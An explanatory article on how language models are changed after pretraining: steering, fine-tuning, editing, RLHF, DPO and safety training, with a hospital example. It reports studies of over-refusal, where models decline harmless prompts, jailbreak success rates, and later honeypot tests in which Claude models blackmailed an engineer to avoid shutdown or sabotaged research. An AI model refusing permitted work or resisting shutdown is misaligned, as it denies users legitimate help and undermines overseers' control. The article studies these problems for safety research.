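# Making Language Models Safer and More Accessible by Fine-Tuning and Editing

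## What it means to change a language model after training

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Its developer first trains it on a very large corpus, mostly from the web. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and it contains no information about events after its training data ends. Developers and users therefore keep changing models after pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Model editing is a small change meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest of the model as it was. People use both to make models safer and to make them useful to more people. These two aims can conflict, because anyone who can cheaply improve a model can also weaken its safeguards,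 often without meaning to.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters and answer questions from staff and patients. It starts with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change. The model writes well but has four problems, which don't all need the same fix: it ignores the hospital's letter format, gives a dose of one drug that the regulator has since lowered, refuses to discuss lethal overdoses with an emergency physician, and is bad at Somali, which many of the patients speak.

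### How text becomes a prediction

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, writes that a model's "knowledge" is in its weights. The quotation marks are apt because the weights together make some continuations more likely than others, rather than storing facts in a table to be looked up.

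Pretraining sets those numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a high loss and a confident right one produces almost none. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They eventually have to stop collecting data, and the model's training data ends at that cutoff. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a cutoff of 30 September 2024, as Barolo notes. The hospital's outdated dose is a defect caused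 by such a cutoff.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in a way that makes later changes to it easy to follow. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

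A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its "heads" scores the earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and copies a weighted mix of their information into the current token's stream. Attention is how a penicillin allergy mentioned in the first line of a letter can affect the drug named in the last. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple non-linear function and projects the result back to the original size. According to Barolo, feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, so they contain much of what anyone might want to change. After the last layer, one more multiplication, called the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

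### Changes that leave the weights alone

The easiest way to change a model's answers is to change its input. Prompting means putting instructions or examples in front of the user's question. Retrieval means having software search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. For a single outdated dose, retrieval from the hospital's drug list is the obvious first thing to try. But everything has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Mitchell (2024), in *From Pre-trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems*, also points out that retrieval adds complexity and leaves open what happens when the retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training. Providers can also place a separate classifier around a model to block requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this with Claude Fable 5.1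 for cybersecurity, and acknowledges that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses.

Steering works on the model's insides while it runs. In the version that Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied, the experimenter records the residual stream on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, and averages the differences into a direction v. During use, a chosen layer's stream x becomes

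x′ = x + αv

where α sets the strength and the sign. The hospital could turn refusal down this way for emergency staff and leave it untouched on the page that patients see. Raj tried the method on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, choosing each setting so that none of three general-ability tests should drop by more than a fixed budget, and then checked the frozen settings on fresh data. With a budget of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings that applied any steering kept both the intended effect and the limit. With three points, 72.7% did. Abilities outside the three tests could still get worse.

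### Changes to the weights

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights on new data. Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and the loss is the same −log p, usually computed on the answer alone. The hospital would use this for Somali and, with a few thousand good letters, for its letter format. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights frozen and train only low-rank adapters, which are small additions to those weights, and this takes far fewer computing resources. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training raises the probability of those that score well.

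For a single fact fine-tuning is a poor tool. Mitchell's example is a model from 2019 that names Theresa May when asked for the prime minister of the UK. Training it on the one corrected answer tends to overfit: the model may get that exact question right, miss a rewording such as "Who is the UK PM?", and change its answers about football. Editing methods try to avoid this. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) sorts them by mechanism. Some calculate a change to particular weights directly. Others train a second network to convert an instruction into a weight update. A further group leaves the weights alone and keeps the corrections in an attached memory, which makes the line between editing and retrieval rather thin. (Some researchers use "editing" for any change at all after pretraining, which makes the word useless for telling these methods apart.)

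How different are these interventions, really? Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, observe that much of a transformer consists of steps of the form Wh + b, where h is the incoming vector, W a matrix of weights and b a fixed vector, the bias. One formula then covers fine-tuning, adapters and steering:

new output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning can change both W and b, while steering amounts to changing b alone. For a step with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, b has 4,096 numbers and W has nearly 17 million. A steering vector adds the same push whatever the input, whereas the effect of a change to W depends on h. In experiments on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, all these methods had the same trade-off between strength and side effects, as pushing harder towards a target concept eventually made the output less coherent or less relevant to the task.

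Once someone has fine-tuned a model, the change itself becomes an object that others can reuse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and called the difference a task vector. Anyone can then compute

new weights = base weights + scale × (tuned weights − base weights)

A scale of 1 gives the tuned model, 0 gives the base, and a value in between applies part of the change. A negative scale moves the model away from what the tuning taught. One way to merge models is to add several task vectors, each with its own scale. The hospital could in principle combine its letter-writing vector with a Somali vector from another group that tuned the same base model, without either side having to share its data.

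Ilharco and colleagues tested subtracting a task vector on GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards. Fine-tuning it on toxic internet comments raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text almost as well as before. They also tried training the model to do badly on toxic text, which eliminated toxic outputs but left the model unable to predict ordinary text.

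### What "safer" and "more accessible" mean

A low rate of bad outputs does not by itself make a model safe in any useful sense. A safer model gives fewer harmful answers, such as working instructions for a poison, and fewer false ones. In a hospital, a wrong dose stated confidently may be a more likely danger than instructions for a poison. If the model acts as an agent that can send messages or alter records, it should also take fewer harmful actions, including when someone has hidden malicious instructions in a document it processes (prompt injection). A change to the model can improve one of these without improving the others.

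Access covers the price of adapting a model, permission to adapt it, and how well the adapted model serves people its makers neglected. With a closed model, the hospital can make only the changes the provider allows. Language affects price as well as quality, since text in languages other than English tends to need more tokens for the same content, as Barolo explains. Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, can also limit access for the people a safeguard is supposed to protect, and it affects some groups more than others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

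### Four tests for any change

Researchers who study model editing use "reliability" to mean whether an edit makes the intended change. *One for All* (2025) defines it as the share of edited questions to which the model now gives the new answer. Similarly, a fine-tuned safeguard is reliable if the model refuses the kinds of requests it was trained on.

A change to a model should carry over to new wordings and situations. The easier test is whether it holds when a question is rephrased. A harder test, called portability, is whether the model can use a new fact in reasoning. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the example of asking which country created the kind of music that Hamid Drake, a jazz drummer, plays. To answer, the model has to combine two facts. The hospital needs portability because a corrected dose is of little use if the model gives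 it when asked but then writes the old one into a prescription plan.

Changing a language model can also affect behavior that was meant to stay the same. For an edit, locality is how well unrelated answers are preserved. For fine-tuning, the corresponding failure is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and then tested it on unrelated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but substantially weakened old abilities, while reinforcement learning achieved similar gains with little loss. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the tuned model's output probabilities had moved from the original's on the new task (the KL divergence), which accounted for about 71% of the variation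 in their language-model runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that damage to the model's internal circuits may explain some of the rest.

A prompt affects a model only while it stays in the context. A weight change persists by default, but later changes can overwrite it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) measured reliability as edits accumulated. On one of two sets of facts, the reliability of ROME, an early editing method, fell from 0.83 after one edit to 0.32 after twenty and 0.06 after fifty. AlphaEdit, a newer method, still scored 0.84 after a hundred. But its portability, which measures how well edits carry over, was only 0.11 after the first edit and 0.15 after the hundredth. A method can therefore pass one test and fail another, which a single headline score would not show.

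### Measuring harm, refusal and general ability

To measure a harmful-response rate, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. There are usually too many answers to read by hand, so a second language model judges them, and the measured rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a model that opens with a disclaimer and then supplies the harmful content counts as complying. To measure the over-refusal rate, researchers send harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how often the model declines.

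A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first measure, which is why the second has to accompany it. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both for 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Four of their results, from a benchmark of borderline prompts called OR-Bench, show how wide the spread is:

| Model | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
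|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Airavata, a model for Hindi speakers, does badly on both harmful answers and over-refusal, while Qwen does well on both, so a model can avoid harmful answers without refusing more legitimate requests. The harm figures are less reliable, because the two judge models that Al Hasan and Biswas compared agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about which answers were harmful. Small differences in harm rates between studies with different judges therefore mean little. Both measures also apply to agents. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

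General ability is simpler to score. Researchers run standard question sets before and after the change and compare accuracy, using MMLU for academic knowledge, HellaSwag for common sense and GSM8K for arithmetic word problems. But averages hide losses, because a model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model got right before the change and wrong after it, and subtracts the number expected from lucky guessing. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, its formula attributes reversals on 2% of the questions to luck.

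Counted this way, the widely used training pipelines that Harmon and colleagues examined caused low to moderate forgetting, less than much earlier work would suggest. They also found similar amounts of forgetting from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which is hard to reconcile with the result of Shenfeld and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the cleaner comparison, using the same prompts for both methods, but Harmon and colleagues studied models closer to the ones people use. Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, caused its largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge while improving mathematics, so a hospital that checked only the average score could easily miss the losses.

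## Fine-tuning on preferences, and its cost in refusals

Instruction tuning needs people to write good answers, which is slow, and it shows the model no bad ones. Comparing two answers is easier than writing one. A doctor may not have time to write a reply to a patient but can pick the better of two drafts in seconds. Preference tuning fine-tunes a model on such comparisons. Developers use it to make assistants helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests, but the assistants tend to start refusing harmless ones too.

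### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, called demonstrations. They then produced a starting model by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

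Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. To estimate r, developers usually take a copy of the starting model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model with the loss −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). The loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it.

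The last stage maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is that probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly the penalty applies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, so its scores are less reliable for answers unlike them, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty may also limit forgetting, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracks a similar distance.

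Gradients can't pass from the reward back to the model through discrete tokens, so this stage needs reinforcement learning, usually with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. For InstructGPT, this stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

A few dozen contractors following OpenAI's instructions preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say the method aligns the model with that group of contractors, not with human values in any broader sense.

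### When an AI judges the pairs

A model fine-tuned on preferences learns the habits of the people who judge its responses. Anthropic's early RLHF assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful prompts when they made the comparisons.

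Their alternative replaces the human judges of harm with a language model and a list of roughly ten written principles. In a first stage, a model answers harmful prompts, criticises its answers in the light of a principle and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, the tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model receives a multiple-choice question asking which answer better fits a principle, and its choices become the comparisons. Human comparisons for helpfulness go into the same reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. (Training a model on written principles as documents is a separate method.)

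At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than those trained on human feedback. Their instructions were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favours a method designed to avoid evasion. Still, ten principles are far easier to read and understand than tens of thousands of labels, and changing one requires no new human labelling. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that automating the judgements could obscure how decisions are made. A model that judges harm by a mistaken standard will also apply that standard to every pair of answers.

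### Direct preference optimization

Training with PPO is expensive even when the labels are cheap. It needs a frozen reference model and a reward model alongside the model being trained, and it has to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same objective without the reward model or the newly generated answers.

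The derivation starts by guessing the solution. For a given reward r, define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This model takes the reference's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

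Substituting this expression into the RLHF objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*) for each prompt x. The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

As a recipe that is useless, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference that contains only the two models. Putting the model in training in the place of π\* gives the DPO loss:

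loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

For one preference pair with β = 0.1, the loss starts at −log 0.5, or 0.693, because the model being trained is identical to the reference and both log-ratios are 0. If training moves the log-ratio to +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, the model is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the preferred answer and about 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.3), about 0.554. The implied probability that a judge would choose the preferred answer is now 57%. For 90%, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. Small shifts per token can add up to a difference that large, because each log-ratio covers a whole answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long.

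Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight of β × σ(−margin). In the example, σ(−margin) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43, so a pair the model already orders correctly gets less weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO saves a small group a lot of work. A run looks much like supervised fine-tuning on a fixed file of pairs, and the group can often download the file, since many preference datasets are public. The group can compute the reference model's probabilities once, in advance, and doesn't have to train a second model or manage unstable reinforcement learning. Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, reports that the method matched or beat PPO even though the settings were barely adjusted. In a test on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones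 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Those experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, but other groups soon applied DPO to models of 70 billion and over 400 billion.

One weakness of DPO is that its loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. If one kind of answer wins every comparison in the data, training keeps pushing the model away from the reference, whatever the value of β. In safety data, the refusal often wins every comparison. Researchers have since proposed modified losses, versions without a reference model, and direct weight edits that imitate DPO's effect.

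### What it achieves on harmful requests

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching pretrained models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, the same fine-tuning with each answer preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They measured how often attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, produced unsafe answers. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

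| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks succeed | Llama: safe prompts refused | Gemma-2-9B: attacks succeed | Gemma: safe prompts refused | Qwen3-8B: attacks succeed | Qwen: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
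| Preference (ORPO) | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Preference tuning with ORPO blocked far more attacks than either supervised method on all three models. It also made the models refuse about a third of the safe prompts, though plain supervised tuning made them refuse even more. Part of ORPO's advantage may come from its data. The supervised runs mixed 4,000 safety prompts with 16,000 ordinary instructions, whereas the ORPO run used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset alone.

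The training objective also affected where refusal happens inside the model. Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal activations between runs on matched harmful and harmless prompts, to find the components that cause or prevent refusal. In the supervised Llama model, an attention head in a late layer had the strongest effect, and it worked against refusal. When the training data included reasoning, a late feed-forward block had the strongest effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread across several feed-forward blocks. In all three models, the internal direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts was more similar between supervised tuning and ORPO than between either of them and training with reasoning.

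This matters if a safeguard that depends on a few components is easier to defeat. The supervised Llama model was especially weak against role-play and similar disguises, and its reliance on attention heads is a plausible reason. But the link is a correlation across a handful of models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the measurements varied a little between runs. Between two runs of the same Gemma model on 256 harmless prompts, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance.

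General reasoning ability does not replace safety training. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested two Microsoft reasoning models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Both did well on ordinary reasoning benchmarks, but they did significantly worse on safety tasks than models trained specifically to reason about safety.

### Why harmless requests set off refusals

Safety training teaches a model to answer every harmful prompt with some form of refusal. The model can therefore lower its loss by associating refusal with anything those prompts have in common, whether or not it makes them harmful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call the harmless part of such a prompt a refusal trigger. One of their training prompts asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Its harmless part is a question about getting documents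 out of a filing cabinet.

The experiment used a version of Llama 3 whose usual refusals had been removed. Before safety training, the model refused about 4% of the sanitised prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all the sanitised ones too. When ordinary harmless instructions were given 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%, and it refused 45% even of prompts reworded until they barely resembled the originals. The ordinary instructions were apparently too different from the prompts that triggered refusals to teach the model which of those were harmful.

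Xue and colleagues replaced some 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers. Refusals fell from 96% to 1% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and from nearly 100% to 59% on the hardest part of OR-Bench. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from 1.4% to 8%, compared with 86% before any safety training. The comparison suggests that a few well-chosen harmless examples can reduce refusals more than thousands of irrelevant ones, although a model that refuses 96% of arithmetic problems is an extreme case that nobody would release.

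A single word can determine whether a model refuses a harmless prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one word with an innocuous synonym in harmless prompts that models had refused. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by 2 points at most. In harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered, appending an alarming word raised refusals by 37 points more than appending a neutral one.

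The wording of the training answers also contributes to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits a safety answer into the refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and the explanation, and identifies the statement as a significant cause. When the same stock phrase follows every harmful prompt in training, the model can predict it from a crude cue in the prompt.

XSTest and OR-Bench are benchmarks for over-refusal. XSTest matches handwritten safe prompts with unsafe counterparts, while OR-Bench has about 80,000 software-generated prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 1,235 national-security attacks in English and Korean with a harmless prompt that has similar keywords.

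The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, which found over-refusal and harmful compliance almost unrelated, covered more than 7 million answers. Some of the refusals were strange. Llama-3-8B protected no one when it refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, or when it refused to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory.

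Refusal behaviour changed little within model families from one generation to the next. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, over-refusal on a hate-speech benchmark went from 6.6% to 8.6%, with almost no harmful answers, while the Qwen models rarely refused harmless prompts in any generation. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that developers' training objectives matter more than architecture or size. That is plausible, but there were only a few generations of each family to compare, and the differences between families were not statistically significant. Protection was also uneven. Airavata, the Hindi model that refused so many harmless prompts, still gave harmful answers to 9% of the hostile prompts about mental disability.

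### A safer model that refused 185 of 250 safe prompts

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation or propaganda while still answering factual questions about the same election. They used a form of self-distillation, in which they put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, recorded the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. A single attempt failed to produce a usable refusal for 20% of the prompts, so they retried with stronger instructions until only 0.2% were left.

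After four passes through about 40,000 examples, the model refused 85% of harmful political prompts, up from 9%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks, which cover harms such as hacking and weapons, fell from 0.263 to 0.001. But it also refused 185 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (74%), up from 5 (2%). Training on one kind of political request had taught the model to refuse nearly everything that looked risky, and the gain in general safety was part of this broader tendency to refuse.

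Adding harmless training data reversed much of the increase in over-refusal. In a separate set of runs, over-refusal was 15% after adding harmless prompts with answers from another source. Replacing those answers with the model's own, after checking them, lowered it to 5%, with a modest rise in unsafe answers. Training on about 5,000 harmless political prompts, each similar to a harmful one, reduced false refusals near the boundary between harmless and harmful from 33% to 4%. It also reduced refusals of the similar harmful prompts from 92% to 88%.

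The over-refusal rate of 74% therefore results from this training mixture and is not an unavoidable effect of making a model safer. ThinkSafe, an earlier recipe for the same model that used harmful prompts on many topics, reported an average unsafe-answer rate of about 5.6% on the same three benchmarks and an over-refusal rate of 1.2%, although its test conditions may have differed slightly. Most users would be better off with the ThinkSafe model. López-Ávila and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one model and one topic, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models or topics.

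### Helping within limits

An emergency physician and a person planning to poison someone may type the same question about lethal overdoses. If a model can only refuse or comply, its choice depends on a guess about the user's intent. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) instead bases safety training on whether the model's answer is safe. Supervised training teaches the model to reason about a written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative. Such a model could answer a question about overdoses by explaining warning signs and emergency treatment, while leaving out anything that would help conceal a poisoning.

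OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was considerably more helpful. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which had similar results and are better evidence that the method caused the improvements. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering something constructive, which is close to what Bai and colleagues wanted from their assistant in 2022.

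Some common measurements count safe and useful replies to harmful requests as safety failures. Xue and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

### Whether safety tuning costs general ability

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, counted as zero if performance holds or improves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines it as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. Whether the loss is inevitable is an empirical question, and the measurements are mixed.

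Fine-tuning on preferences has made some models worse at other tasks. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and translation from French. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests a method with an adjustable strength of alignment. The loss depended on the model and the ability tested. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.2% to 65.5%, a large drop, although the paper calls it slight. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.3 points on the same test, and its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose by a fraction of a point. Both models improved by 5 to 7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

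It also depends on the training objective. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost no safe prompts but scored only 40 to 44% on a sample of 200 MMLU questions, against 53 to 55% after plain supervised tuning. ORPO scored in between. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they make the best over-refusal result in the table above somewhat less impressive.

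Developers can reduce the loss. Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which removed much of InstructGPT's decline without making contractors like its answers less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists later remedies, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the weights most important for reasoning. The 2025 survey notes that a slight loss remained after some of these remedies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, notes that studies of the safety tax measure quite different things, and it recommends testing safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must worsen the other.

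The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models to decline both dangerous questions and questions they did not know enough to answer. The two kinds of refusal largely shared a direction in the models' internal representations. Training the models to decline dangerous questions first substantially reduced their general ability and factual accuracy, whereas the reverse order preserved both.

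## Training on principles and explanations

A model trained on examples of refusal can learn to refuse in response to the wrong feature of a prompt, and the same problem arises with examples of other good conduct. Suppose the hospital's model has learned from a thousand conversations to turn down strangers who ask for a patient's record. Several rules fit those conversations equally well: protect patients' privacy, distrust strangers, or refuse any message that contains the word "record". Which rule the model learned affects its behavior only later, for instance when it is working as an agent and finds a record that a doctor has altered to hide a mistake.

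Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, models from several developers, including Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without the tools an agent uses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that where safety training leaves a gap like this, the model falls back on what it learned about AI systems in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also cites work in which models reverted to tendencies from pretraining after further training.

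### Documents instead of conversations

One way to close the gap is to change those expectations directly. Synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on text that another language model has written for the purpose. The documents look like blog posts, podcast transcripts or short stories, with no user and no assistant, and the training objective is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Developers usually do this after pretraining and before the model learns to chat, so many researchers call it midtraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes training Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion, calls its procedure mechanically equivalent to SDF. (The same technique can implant a single fact.)

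Kutasov and colleagues used SDF to teach Claude its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. They had Claude list about a hundred kinds of document and split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude then drafted several documents for each of the several thousand subtypes, and a fresh copy of Claude revised every draft. The researchers told Claude not to invent facts about the world and to use a mixture of tones, including some criticism of the constitution.

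Kutasov and colleagues also converted each set of documents into questions and answers, in which the assistant explains its constitution in chats. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, although the difference on open-ended questions was small. They guess that a model is used to learning true information from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

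Developers could also introduce explanations earlier, during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. At different points, they began adding refusal examples and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. With ordinary sampling, the safest pretrained models were those given this material starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The least safe model was trained only on harmless text throughout, so explaining harm seems to work better than leaving it out of the training data.

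### Giving reasons in the answers

Before turning to documents, Kutasov and colleagues tried training on examples of good behavior in scenarios similar to their tests. The tests were honeypots, scenarios that give an agent a goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned on those, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

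They then produced the answers differently, instructing the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, much as López-Ávila and colleagues did with their instruction to refuse. The resulting answers discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bait. In one, the agent explains that changing some performance data would falsify records, and decides to object openly to how people are using the data.

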